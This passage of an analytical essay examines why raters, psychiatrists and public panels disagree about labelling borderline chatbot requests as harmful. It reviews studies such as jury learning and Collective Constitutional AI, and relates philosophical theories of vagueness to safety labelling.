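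However, the experts agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.055. If they flagged a quarter of the comments overall, two of them would agree on about 62.5% by chance, and this kappa would put their actual agreement at about 65%. They also had different aims. One mainly wanted to keep discussions on topic, while others cared more about broadening them or enforcing rules. The question covered much more than harm. The experts also saw information about each comment that the crowdworkers didn't, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

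Reddit moderators agree more often. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Logs record what moderators did, so they would not show that a moderator disagreed but let a decision stand. Still, even people applying their own community's rules, often for years, disagree about a substantial minority of cases.

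### Three psychiatrists

Mental health is a harder test, because a bad answer can contribute to a death and psychiatrists have long professional training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They first practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities without knowing which model had written it.

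The table shows their agreement on five of these qualities. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between answers, and researchers usually call a value below 0.40 poor. Krippendorff's alpha works like kappa, and a value of 0 means agreement was no better than chance.

| Quality | ICC for one rater | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
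| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Disagreement was larger for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than for those about ADHD (0.46). Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, although in their figures, disagreement was very slightly higher for answers that might reinforce hallucinations.

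In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone and scored harmless answers fairly generously. Psychiatrist B wanted the person to go on to seek help, so a safe but cold answer could fail. Psychiatrist C cared most about cultural context and gave the lowest scores overall. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from these clinical frameworks, all of which they consider legitimate, and that more training in the rating scales wouldn't remove it.

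The scores for boundaries fit this explanation best. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. These different standards also explain why alpha was negative. If A had given every answer a 4 and C had given every answer a 2, alpha for the two of them would have been close to −1, even though neither had ranked any answer above another.

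C's requirement is clear, since it is usually obvious whether an answer contains such a reminder. So A and C mainly disagreed about what good boundaries are, rather than interpreting a vague standard differently. A developer could remove much of this disagreement by adding one sentence to the guideline, but couldn't use psychiatric expertise to determine what that sentence should say.

Hiring more psychiatrists wouldn't solve this problem either. The reliability of an average score from n raters is

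n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

If other psychiatrists resembled these three, a panel of sixteen would be enough to reach 0.60 on boundaries, which researchers usually call good. A second panel of sixteen would then give similar averages. But averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which neither of them thinks is right.

Weaknesses in the study make its broader conclusions less certain. Only one psychiatrist represented each framework, so differences attributed to the frameworks could come from how each person uses a rating scale. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement could be inconsistency within each psychiatrist's own ratings. The psychiatrists' opinions about whether people should use AI for mental health support at all also influenced their scores. ICC can also be low without large disagreements if most of the answers are about equally good.

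Jafari and colleagues reasonably call their result an existence proof. Three qualified people who had trained together applied consistently different standards, which shows that experts don't automatically agree on where to draw the line. The result doesn't show how often this happens in psychiatry or in other fields.

Experts could also have the smaller role of ruling out clear errors. All three psychiatrists would presumably reject an answer that encouraged a patient with delusions to act on them. The study didn't include deliberately bad answers to test this, and the low agreement on correctness is a reason for caution. Jafari and colleagues still consider expert evaluation essential.

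For *Expertise as Proxy*, Pota interviewed raters whom companies had hired as experts because they had a master's degree or a doctorate. He argues that hiring by degree works in fields where a question usually has one correct answer, but that in the humanities and social sciences it reduces expertise to remembering facts. Hiring by degree also leaves open how a developer can recognise an expert without already knowing the right answers.

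### Estimating a risk and deciding how much is too much

Judging whether an answer is harmful often involves estimating how likely a bad outcome is and how bad it would be, as well as deciding how much risk to accept in return for the answer's benefits. That decision sets the line between "harmful" and "safe".

Suppose someone wants to stop taking an antidepressant because of its side effects but can't see a doctor for six weeks, and asks a chatbot how to reduce the dose. Two psychiatrists agree that giving 1,000 such people a general schedule, instead of advice to wait, would spare 300 of them six weeks of side effects but cause six additional relapses into severe depression. These figures are invented, but psychiatrists can study effects like these.

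The schedule does more harm than good if one relapse is worse than 50 (300/6) cases of six weeks of side effects. The two psychiatrists agree about every medical fact in the example, but they weigh the harms differently. One considers a relapse 30 times as bad as six weeks of side effects and labels the answer "safe". The other considers it 100 times as bad and labels the answer "harmful".

Their expertise can still settle the label when the facts are clear enough. If the answer led to 30 additional relapses, anyone who considers a relapse more than 10 times as bad as one person's side effects would judge that it does more harm than good, so both psychiatrists would reject it. If it led to only two, the ratio would have to exceed 150, and both would accept it. In the original case, someone who has been through a relapse may understand better than either psychiatrist how bad it is. But that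 doesn't settle how many other people's side effects one relapse should outweigh, unless that question also has a right answer.

Expertise is therefore a better basis for estimating harm than for deciding where to draw the line, but the psychiatrists in the real study didn't agree well on the estimates either. Their scores for the likelihood and severity of harm were also strongly correlated (0.914), which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that the psychiatrists relied on an overall impression of risk. The paper also describes the direction of its harm scale in two conflicting ways, which makes individual likelihood and severity scores hard to interpret.

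Part of the reason may be that the psychiatrists saw only one message and one answer. They didn't know the person's age, history or support from others, so each had to imagine who was asking. As with request 6, many of these cases may seem borderline only because they lack detail. Psychiatrists also struggle to predict suicide even in patients they can meet. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of many studies in which clinical judgement did only slightly better than chance. Experts' estimates deserve more trust when there are records of what happened to earlier patients, as with common drug reactions.

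A developer could ask experts for the estimate and the verdict separately, to learn which one they disagree about. Jafari and colleagues also suggest that experts should state their clinical framework before rating. The developer of a crisis hotline could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits people in immediate danger. The developer of a general chatbot can't do this as easily, because the next user could be in crisis or curious about ways to cope with stress.

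Any framework the developer chooses will leave some users worse off. Frequent reminders that a chatbot isn't a professional may stop people from relying on it too much, but they may also drive away someone who has no other support. Patients, caregivers and peer support workers know things about these effects that psychiatrists may not. Jafari and colleagues expect that consulting these groups as well would probably increase the disagreement.

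## The view that the public should decide, or that disagreement should be kept

People who know all the facts about Martin's office can still disagree about request 6, the joke about his wrong figures, just as two psychiatrists can agree on a risk and disagree about whether to accept it. If neither side has made a mistake, the developer can't settle the disagreement by finding better judges. Some writers conclude that a representative group of the public has the right to decide what counts as harmful. Others think developers shouldn't impose a single standard, and want them to train models on the whole range of opinion or let the standard vary between users and communities.

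### Why a random group might have the right to decide

A town that disagrees about closing its main street to cars can vote on it without first proving which side is right. The losers have some reason to accept the result, because their votes counted as much as anyone else's. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to chatbots in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They follow the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair rather than the one true moral theory.

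A developer couldn't hold an election over every borderline request, but it could ask a random sample of the population. Coyne relies on philosophers such as Alexander Guerrero, who argue for choosing political representatives by lottery. A lottery gives everyone the same chance to serve and prevents the developer from picking people who already agree with it. A large random sample also tends to resemble the population. With 1,000 people, the share who call request 5 harmful would usually be within about three percentage points of the population's share.

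Coyne limits the panel's authority to reasonable views of what "harmful" means, so it could draw the line at request 5 or request 7 but couldn't declare request 10 harmless. He thinks public authority suits political controversies best. One of his examples is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. Although the election had a winner, he thinks the choice between answering and refusing still needs democratic input.

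A developer that gives a panel this authority can't manage its members like contractors. It shouldn't dismiss them for giving answers that differ from the ones it set in advance, or treat low agreement as a sign of poor work, since it recruited them to represent people who disagree. It also has to say which population they represent. If a chatbot has users in Kenya and Canada, the argument from equal votes doesn't justify letting Canadians decide for Kenyans what counts as harmful.

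### Representative pools and diverse pools

A rater pool is representative if its make-up roughly matches the population's, and diverse if its members differ widely in relevant ways. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population. A representative panel of 1,000 would include about 50 of its members, who would lose any vote against everyone else. A random panel of 12 would have a 54% chance of including no one from the group. A diverse panel of 12 might reserve three seats for the group, giving it a quarter of the votes, five times its share of the population.

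Coyne points out that the right choice depends on what the raters are for. Proportions matter if the developer wants to know where most people draw the line, or wants a panel with the right to draw it, but matter less if the developer is looking for harms it has overlooked. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defend diversity with an argument like the standpoint theorists'. In their example, researchers studying primates explained social hierarchies mainly by what males did, until more women entered the field and noticed the active role of females.

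A majority vote can override the few people who notice a harm, as the Tigray study showed, so a developer could use both kinds of pool. People who have experienced bullying at work could explain to a representative panel how jokes like request 6 affect them before the panel votes.

### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that lets a developer choose, after collecting the ratings, whose judgements count. They used a public collection of 107,620 social media comments, in which five people had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters had stated their gender, race, political affiliation and other details. If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", raters disagreed 35.9% of the time.

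The system learns to predict how each rater would score a new comment, based on the comment's text, the rater's earlier ratings and the groups the rater belongs to. The developer describes a jury, for example six women and six men. The system then draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings in each and takes the median of those averages. The comment counts as toxic if the median is at least 1.

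On average, the predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points. A standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for everyone, was off by 0.90. A version given the raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so group membership alone accounted for less than a third of the improvement. This means a developer who reserves a seat for "a conservative woman" knows less about how she will vote than the description suggests.

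The researchers asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times as high as in the dataset, or about nine of the twelve seats. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Raters disagreed more often about the comments whose labels changed (46.4%) than about the others (37.2%), so most of the changes were probably to borderline comments.

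The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of choosing a jury. When both systems had to predict the average rating of the same ten people, the jury system was wrong by 0.27 points and the standard classifier by 0.41, so the two systems would sometimes disagree even if the jury had the same make-up as the dataset. A fairer comparison would use the jury system for both the moderators' juries and a jury with the dataset's original make-up. An error of 0.27 is large enough to misclassify a comment whose true average is 1.1.

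In a borderline case, whoever allocates the jury's seats can decide the label by changing a single seat. Suppose a developer fills twelve seats from the two invented pools described earlier, in which 37% of pool A and 63% of pool B call request 5 harmful. With six jurors from each pool, the expected share of "harmful" votes is 50%. Moving one seat from A to B raises it to 52%, and moving one from B to A instead lowers it to 48%.

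It is doubtful that a jury in jury learning has authority in Coyne's sense, although he uses jury learning as an example of the authority role. He requires a random or representative group, while the moderators deliberately gave some groups extra seats. Most said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and several wanted jurors with relevant experience, which is a reason to expect better evidence from those jurors. The jurors also don't decide anything, because the system only predicts what they would say. These simulated jurors can't change their minds after hearing an argument, which the experts on the Tigray war often did.

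Gordon and colleagues recognise several of these dangers. A developer who chooses racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and a platform could use its jury to avoid blame for its decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can object to it. They also suggest letting anyone try other juries in a public version of the system.

### Letting the public write the principles

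Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked the public to write the principles that an AI rater applies. They recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools didn't allow them to match by race. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have removed a large part of the public.

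Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't do that.

Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, one almost twice as large as the other. The researchers then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the two groups' levels of agreement:

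score = P(agree | larger group) × P(agree | smaller group)

A statement that 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group agreed with would score only 0.45, even though about 76% of all participants would support it. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution for Claude at the time. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it. They reworded the statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

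About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories of a standard test. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

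On political survey questions, though, the chatbot refused more often, and its answers matched Americans' opinions two to three percentage points less well across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the principles about impartiality. The participants seem to have wanted a chatbot that keeps out of politics rather than one that shares their politics. A developer therefore can't learn how people want a chatbot to behave just by measuring how closely its opinions match theirs.

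Human raters found little difference in harm between the models. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The score is labeled harmlessness in the paper's text and harmfulness in its table, but the difference is small either way.

The experiment is good evidence that members of the public can write a usable constitution, but much weaker evidence that they can settle borderline cases, because the scoring favours statements that almost everyone accepts. People can agree that a chatbot should be respectful and still disagree about whether the joke in request 6 is respectful. During training, an AI rater made that decision, as it does when a company writes the constitution. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and they didn't directly measure how well it followed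 the principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle. To decide borderline cases themselves, the participants would have needed to vote on requests as well as principles.

### OpenAI's public consultation

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and about a third of whom lived in the United States. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests that people might reasonably want answered differently, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

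People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements mainly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is an imperfect measure of support for the Spec because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data. Where the Spec is vague, as it would be on a borderline request, the model may have ranked answers by what people usually like.

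OpenAI used two methods to turn the results into proposed changes to the Spec. A researcher read the responses and suggested changes, while an AI system suggested its own and tested whether they would bring the model's rankings closer to the participants'. Staff then adopted some proposals and postponed or rejected others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, the popular requests that OpenAI turned down concerned tailored political content and erotica for adults.

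In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. OpenAI had a reason to keep the final decision, because people who judge one conversation at a time may not think about what happens when a tool for political persuasion reaches millions. But it didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It also focused on preferences they shared and left their disagreements for later research. If they had disagreed about request 6, this process would have given OpenAI no way to settle the disagreement.

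Coyne warns that a developer may advertise a process as independent while keeping control of it, and so appear less responsible for the results than it is. OpenAI has been fairly open about keeping control. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that people from many teams inside the company approve the final changes, and lists public feedback as one of several sources of ideas.

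Other work has produced better data about what people want. OpenAI followed its survey with CoVal, a dataset that pairs value-laden requests with criteria written by participants, and uses these criteria to identify the values behind opposing preferences. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than models' answers. People who see only polite refusals of request 6 can't show in their ratings that they would have preferred the joke. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) bases its preference data on a values survey with nationally representative samples, because current models disproportionately reflect Western values. None of these datasets gives its contributors a binding vote on what a chatbot does.

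### Keeping the disagreement

Even a perfectly representative panel would impose its decision on the people it outvoted. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) argues against seeking a single standard for everyone, because what people value depends on their situation. People can interpret a value differently, need different means to achieve it, or rank it differently against other values. One group may hear "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems" as hate speech and another as a political opinion. People who agree that it is hate speech may still disagree about how much free speech to give up to prevent it. Arzberger and colleagues want developers to record raters' situations along with their labels, and to let models adapt to the user's situation.

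Training on soft labels is one way to preserve the disagreement among raters until somebody chooses a cut-off. A chatbot could avoid a cut-off by refusing each request at a rate equal to the share of people who would want it refused. For request 6 and pool A, it would refuse 63% of the time. But users can ask again, and if each attempt is independent, someone who tries three times has a 75% chance of getting the joke. The refusals would therefore barely hinder a determined user. Two people with identical requests could also get different treatment for no reason anyone could give them.

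A chatbot can also describe the disagreement in its answer. When someone asks whether a joke is offensive, it can explain why some people would laugh and others would be hurt. This works well for questions, but in request 6 the user asks for a joke. Critics of pluralism can fairly reply that explaining both sides without writing the joke is still a refusal.

The chatbot can sometimes avoid taking a side by asking whether Martin enjoys this kind of teasing, or by offering a joke about spreadsheets that doesn't mention his mistake. This helps when facts are missing or when a milder joke would satisfy the user. If the user has explained everything and wants the original joke, the chatbot has to take a side.

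A model doesn't have to take the same side for everyone, however. Arzberger and colleagues think developers can often group people by culture, location or similar factors, so adapting to people's values needn't require a separate standard for each person. A comedy club and a primary school could have different standards, and each could apply its own consistently. The reply that a model must either answer or refuse is then weaker, because it shows only that each request needs a decision.

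### Martin and other people's settings

OpenAI's Model Spec already lets users or developers change some of its rules, called defaults, but nobody outside the company can change its hard rules. If a user asks the chatbot to roast him, for example, it should generally do so despite the default against abuse.

A user who asks for insults about himself accepts the risk of being hurt, but if he asks for insults about Martin, he accepts that risk on Martin's behalf. Suppose Martin has 20 colleagues drawn at random from pool A, and each has a chatbot that applies that colleague's own threshold for harm. About 84% of the pool calls request 7 harmful, but there is a 97% chance that at least one colleague's chatbot would write the joke if asked. For request 8, which about 95% call harmful, the chance is still more than 60%. Martin's protection would depend on his most permissive colleague, who may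 also be the one most likely to ask.

Defenders of personal lines can reply by limiting what users may change. They could let people adjust how a chatbot talks to them but not how it helps them talk about others. Or they could allow personal lines only within a range, so that nobody's chatbot would write request 7. OpenAI's hard rules are limits of this kind, but they mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and illegal acts, so they wouldn't obviously cover a cruel joke that breaks no law.

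Somebody has to set the limits, and "harmful to others" has borderline cases too. But this brings back only part of the problem, because a developer can put the limits where far more people agree. In pool A, 95% would support a limit at request 8, while only 63% support a single line at request 6. The drawback is that Martin gets no protection from jokes like request 7, which most people consider harmful.

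Letting each community draw its own line gives limited protection, because a majority can outvote the person being harmed. If Martin's office chose one setting for everybody, his colleagues might vote to allow mockery of him. None of the studies described here tested whether adjustable lines increase harm to third parties.

### Minorities under a majority's line

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with legal reasoning, objects that letting the public write an AI's constitution involves a kind of majority rule. A majority may permit attacks that it doesn't recognise as attacks, such as a call to "clean the cockroaches", or treat a minority's ordinary way of speaking as abusive.

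The usual defence of majority rule is that people who lose one vote can win the next. Coyne notes that this defence is most convincing when the same people vote on many issues. Someone who finds request 5 harmful may lose that vote but win one on medical advice. The defence fails for a group that always loses on the questions that matter most to it.

Group-aware consensus was meant to prevent this, but it protects only the smaller of the two voting groups, and not a minority whose votes aren't distinctive enough for the software to group its members separately. Suppose such a minority makes up 5% of both groups and all its members reject a principle that everyone else accepts. Agreement is then 95% in each group, which gives a score of 0.90, so the principle would still be far above the cut-off despite their objections.

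Jury learning offers a more direct remedy, because a developer can give extra seats to the people a comment targets. The developer can automate this, for example by adding women to the jury when a comment concerns women's rights. But extra seats depart from the equal votes that gave a representative panel its claim to authority. Random selection doesn't justify them, so the developer would have to argue, perhaps rightly, that these jurors know more or that people who bear a risk should have more say over it.

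### Reasons to accept the result

Schuster and Kilov (2025) raise a broader objection in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*. They consider crowdsourcing, RLHF and Constitutional AI, and ask why someone who disagrees with a model's answer to a controversial moral question should accept it. A good reason could be epistemic, if the method tends to find the right answer, or political, if the method is a legitimate way to settle the matter even when its answer is wrong. They conclude that current methods provide neither kind of reason.

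The objection is convincing for most of the methods described so far. Suppose the chatbot writes the joke in request 6 because two contractors outvoted a third. Martin has little reason to think the contractors are better judges than he is, and they had no right to decide for him. If an AI rater made the decision, he could raise the same objections to the people who wrote its principles and the text it learned from.

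A representative panel with a binding vote would supply part of the missing political reason, because Martin could have been chosen for it and the developer would have promised to obey it. The methods tested so far don't provide such a panel. Jury learning lets the developer pick the jurors, Huang's participants voted only on principles, and OpenAI treated its participants as advisers. Even a binding panel would give no political reason to someone in a country it didn't represent. Developers could also reply that they don't need a public mandate for every joke, any more than a newspaper needs one for its cartoons. This is reasonable for minor matters of taste, but weaker when a chatbot's standard for harm affects people who never chose to use it.

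Himmelreich (2023), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, doubts that more public participation is the right response. He argues that participation takes a lot of resources, which can create injustice, and that it duplicates institutions that already govern on the public's behalf. He would rather make those institutions more democratic.

The time required is a serious problem for anyone who wants the public to vote on individual requests. If a panel of 101 people spent one minute on each of the 182,831 prompts used in *Constitutional AI*, the work would take about 308,000 hours. A panel could instead rule on a few hundred borderline cases and leave the rest to raters or a model that applies its rulings. Legislatures and courts are better placed to set the outer limits, for instance by making threats and harassment illegal. But they rarely rule on a joke that is cruel but lawful, so the developer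 will decide such cases if the public doesn't.

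## Is there a right answer in a borderline case?

If there is no right answer about whether request 5 is safe, experts can't correct other people about it, and a large majority isn't evidence of its safety. A public vote doesn't require a right answer, because people can also vote on matters that no inquiry could settle. The choice between these methods therefore depends partly on whether borderline cases have right answers, and philosophers of vagueness disagree about that. They usually write about heaps, tall men and patches of colour, but their theories also apply to a rater who knows every relevant fact about Martin and still has to choose a label.

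### The sorites argument

Written out in full, the sorites argument about the ten requests has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Request 1 is not harmful.
2. If any request in the series is not harmful, the next one is not harmful either.
3. Therefore, request 10 is not harmful.

The conclusion is clearly false. Since request 1 is harmless, the small-step premise (number 2) must be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the logician George Boolos with a separate reason to reject it. The premise implies plausible claims, such as that request 6 is harmless if request 5 is, but it also implies that a joke about Martin's breakdown is harmless if a joke about his coffee is.

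Rejecting the premise creates a new problem. In standard logic, it means that one request is the last harmless one and the next, only slightly crueller, is harmful. A developer who draws the line after request 5 has to explain why one sharper word matters there and not after request 4, and would have to give the same kind of explanation for any other line. The argument also works in reverse. If request 10 is harmful and no small step changes that, the birthday card is harmful too.

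If the steps between the ten requests seem too large, we can add more requests in between, for example by letting one more colleague hear the joke each time. With a thousand requests, the small-step premise looks even more plausible, and the conclusion is just as absurd.

The paradox casts doubt on the claim that a developer's line marks where "harmful" begins, but the developer can still adopt the line because it is useful.

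### A line that nobody can find

Epistemicists think there is a sharp line and that vagueness is ignorance of where it is. Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, holds that statements made with vague words are true or false, but that people can't know which in borderline cases. On this view, the small-step premise is false at one step, and nobody can tell which.

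Williamson thinks that people's use of a word fixes its boundary. In passages from his 1994 book that Kerr and Scharp (2022) quote in *The End of Vagueness*, he denies that there is a formula for calculating the boundary from usage. In particular, the boundary needn't be where a majority stops agreeing. If usage favours neither answer, he treats falsity as the default, so in that case it is false that request 5 is harmful.

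This default is awkward for labelling because the result seems to depend on whether the question asks about "harmful" or "safe". If usage is also evenly balanced about whether request 5 is "safe", the same reasoning makes it not safe, as well as not harmful. A developer could avoid the conflict by defining "safe" as "not harmful", but it could equally define "harmful" as "not safe", which would give request 5 the opposite label.

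Williamson uses luck to explain why nobody can know where the line is. Suppose the line falls between requests 5 and 6, and a rater believes that request 5 is harmless. If people had used the word slightly differently, the line might have fallen between requests 4 and 5, and her belief would have been false. She is therefore right by luck and doesn't know that request 5 is harmless. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of 'Vagueness'*, adds that his explanation predicts higher-order vagueness, meaning that it is also unclear where the unclear cases begin (request 4 might or might not be one). Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, accept for the sake of argument that there are sharp lines, but find this explanation of our ignorance unsatisfactory.

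If epistemicism is right, a rater who labels request 5 is guessing at a fact. When two raters disagree, one of them is mistaken, even if neither was careless. A whole pool can be wrong too, since its members are only some of the people whose usage determines where the line falls. It also makes sense to speak of the probability that the request is harmful, because there is a fact about whether it is. A developer can therefore set a cut-off by comparing how bad the two possible errors would be, but still can't get that probability directly from the votes.

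Many philosophers find it hard to believe that people's untidy habits of speech could set an exact line. In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane objects that speakers' intentions can't set it, since speakers don't know where it is, and that epistemicists don't explain what does.

### Several admissible lines

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) describes vagueness as a "deficiency of meaning". He invents a word, "nice", which applies to numbers above 15 but not to numbers below 13. The rules for the word don't cover 14, so nobody is ignorant about whether 14 is nice. People could decide to call it nice, and Fine would regard this as extending the word's meaning rather than changing it.

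On the theory that Fine develops, supervaluationism, a claim is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its words completely precise. It is false if it is false on every one of them, and otherwise it is neither. Suppose the admissible lines for "harmful" fall after requests 4, 5, 6 and 7:

| Claim | Line after 4 | Line after 5 | Line after 6 | Line after 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 5 is harmful | True | False | False | False |
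| Request 6 is harmful | True | True | False | False |
| Request 8 is harmful | True | True | True | True |
| Some request is the first harmful one | True | True | True | True |

The claim about request 8 is true, while the claims about requests 5 and 6 are neither true nor false. The small-step premise is false because it fails somewhere in every column. But it fails at a different step in each column, so no particular step is the one where harm begins.

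The final row shows how the theory solves the paradox and why critics distrust the solution. Supervaluationists have to say that there is a first harmful request while denying that any particular request is the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics complain that supervaluationists assert a sharp threshold and then explain that they don't really mean it.

The table also has sharp boundaries, between requests 4 and 5 and between requests 7 and 8. MacFarlane considers this a powerful argument for epistemicism. If every plausible theory has boundaries that nobody can locate, we gain little by abandoning standard ideas about truth.

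A supervaluationist would say that neither label for request 5 is true. A rater who has to choose one is making a small decision about how to use the word "harmful", whether or not she realises it. If everyone in pool A called request 5 harmful, they would all be saying something untrue, unless their agreement showed that the word's meaning had become settled there. Raters who disagree have in effect picked different columns of the table. Neither the number of columns in which a claim is true nor the number of raters who accept it measures the claim's probability.

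### Views that permit both answers

Other philosophers think competent people may answer either way. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, rejects the idea of a hidden line but also doesn't want to treat borderline cases as gaps between truth and falsity. He suggests that when two people disagree about a clear case, at least one of them must have made some kind of cognitive error, but in a borderline case both conflicting answers can be beyond criticism. Égré (2026), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, gives the example of "old", since a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old may disagree about the age at which someone becomes old.

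The philosopher Diana Raffman also defends permissible disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she has some evidence that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, which suggests that competent speakers don't have to treat any shade as borderline. Similarly, a rater who never hesitates over the series about Martin may still understand the word "harmful" well.

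Contextualists add that what a word applies to can shift during a conversation. MacFarlane explains that Raffman and Stewart Shapiro, among others, use this to explain why the small-step premise is appealing. On their account, the boundary is always somewhere other than where people are looking in the series, so they never find two neighbouring requests that differ. A rater who has just passed request 4 may therefore label request 5 "safe", and may label it "harmful" after working down from request 10, without being wrong or changing her mind. Whether the order of items affects real raters this way is an empirical question.

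If these views are right, a whole pool can be wrong about request 10 but not about request 5. Disagreement over request 5 then doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, and a developer that corrects the minority is imposing a preference.

One objection to the view that both answers are permitted is that people lose confidence in their answer when they learn that a case is borderline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who admits that his ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" is admitting that he doesn't know it is seaworthy. If both answers were permitted, he would have no more reason to back down than a teacher who writes "judgment" and learns that "judgement" is also correct. The ferry example is strong for safety labelling, because passengers would want the owner to have doubts. However, part of its force may come from uncertainty about whether the ferry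 will sink, which is a fact about the ferry and not about the word.

MacFarlane repeats another objection, from the philosopher Jason Stanley. People naturally go along a row of patches saying "this one is red, and this one is too". If what counts as "red" shifted along the way, each "too" would compare the patch with a property the word no longer expressed.

### The apple sorter

MacFarlane begins his own theory with the example of a trainee on his first day in an apple-sorting plant. Large apples go to the supermarket, and small and medium ones become juice. The supervisor holds up one apple after another and calls it large, medium or small, and the trainee soon starts to predict what she will say. He could read the apples' sizes off a millimetre grid on the conveyor belt, so what he is learning is how big an apple has to be to count as large in this plant.

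According to MacFarlane, when the supervisor calls an 84 mm apple large, she is proposing a shared plan to count apples of at least that size as large. If the trainee accepts, the plan still doesn't settle whether an 83 mm apple is large, so the supervisor can later call that one large or medium without contradicting herself. For MacFarlane, vagueness is indecision about where to draw lines, and people reduce it by deciding more cases.

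This is close to what happened when OpenAI's researchers answered InstructGPT raters' questions in a chat room. When a rater who already knows everything about request 5 learns that it is acceptable, she adopts the developer's plan for such requests but learns nothing new about Martin.

MacFarlane gives a practical explanation of the small-step premise. People usually have reasons to keep their options open, so a proposal to draw an exact line seems unreasonable. An admissions office, for instance, shouldn't fix a minimum score before reading the applications, because the scores may have a natural gap or the applicants may be unusually strong. Once people have accepted one small step, they also find it hard to justify refusing the next. But a sharp line is consistent with the meaning of "large". MacFarlane thinks it can be sensible to draw one when workers have to classify every item consistently,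 can apply the criterion reliably and know from the start which criterion will be most useful.

Safety labelling meets only some of these conditions. A developer needs consistent labels for all its training examples, but raters have no equivalent of a millimetre grid for measuring cruelty, and new kinds of request keep appearing. A developer therefore has more reason than the apple plant to start with clear cases and later revise where it draws the line between harmful and harmless.

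If MacFarlane is right, a pool of raters can't be mistaken about request 5 in the way someone can be mistaken about an apple's diameter. It can still make a bad decision, such as one that defeats the purpose of the labels or conflicts with earlier rulings. Raters who disagree have different plans, and they have to coordinate rather than investigate to resolve the disagreement. The trainee goes along with his supervisor because of her position and because he wants to classify apples as she does. Raters who each give a personal opinion have no supervisor, so somebody still has to decide whose proposals count.

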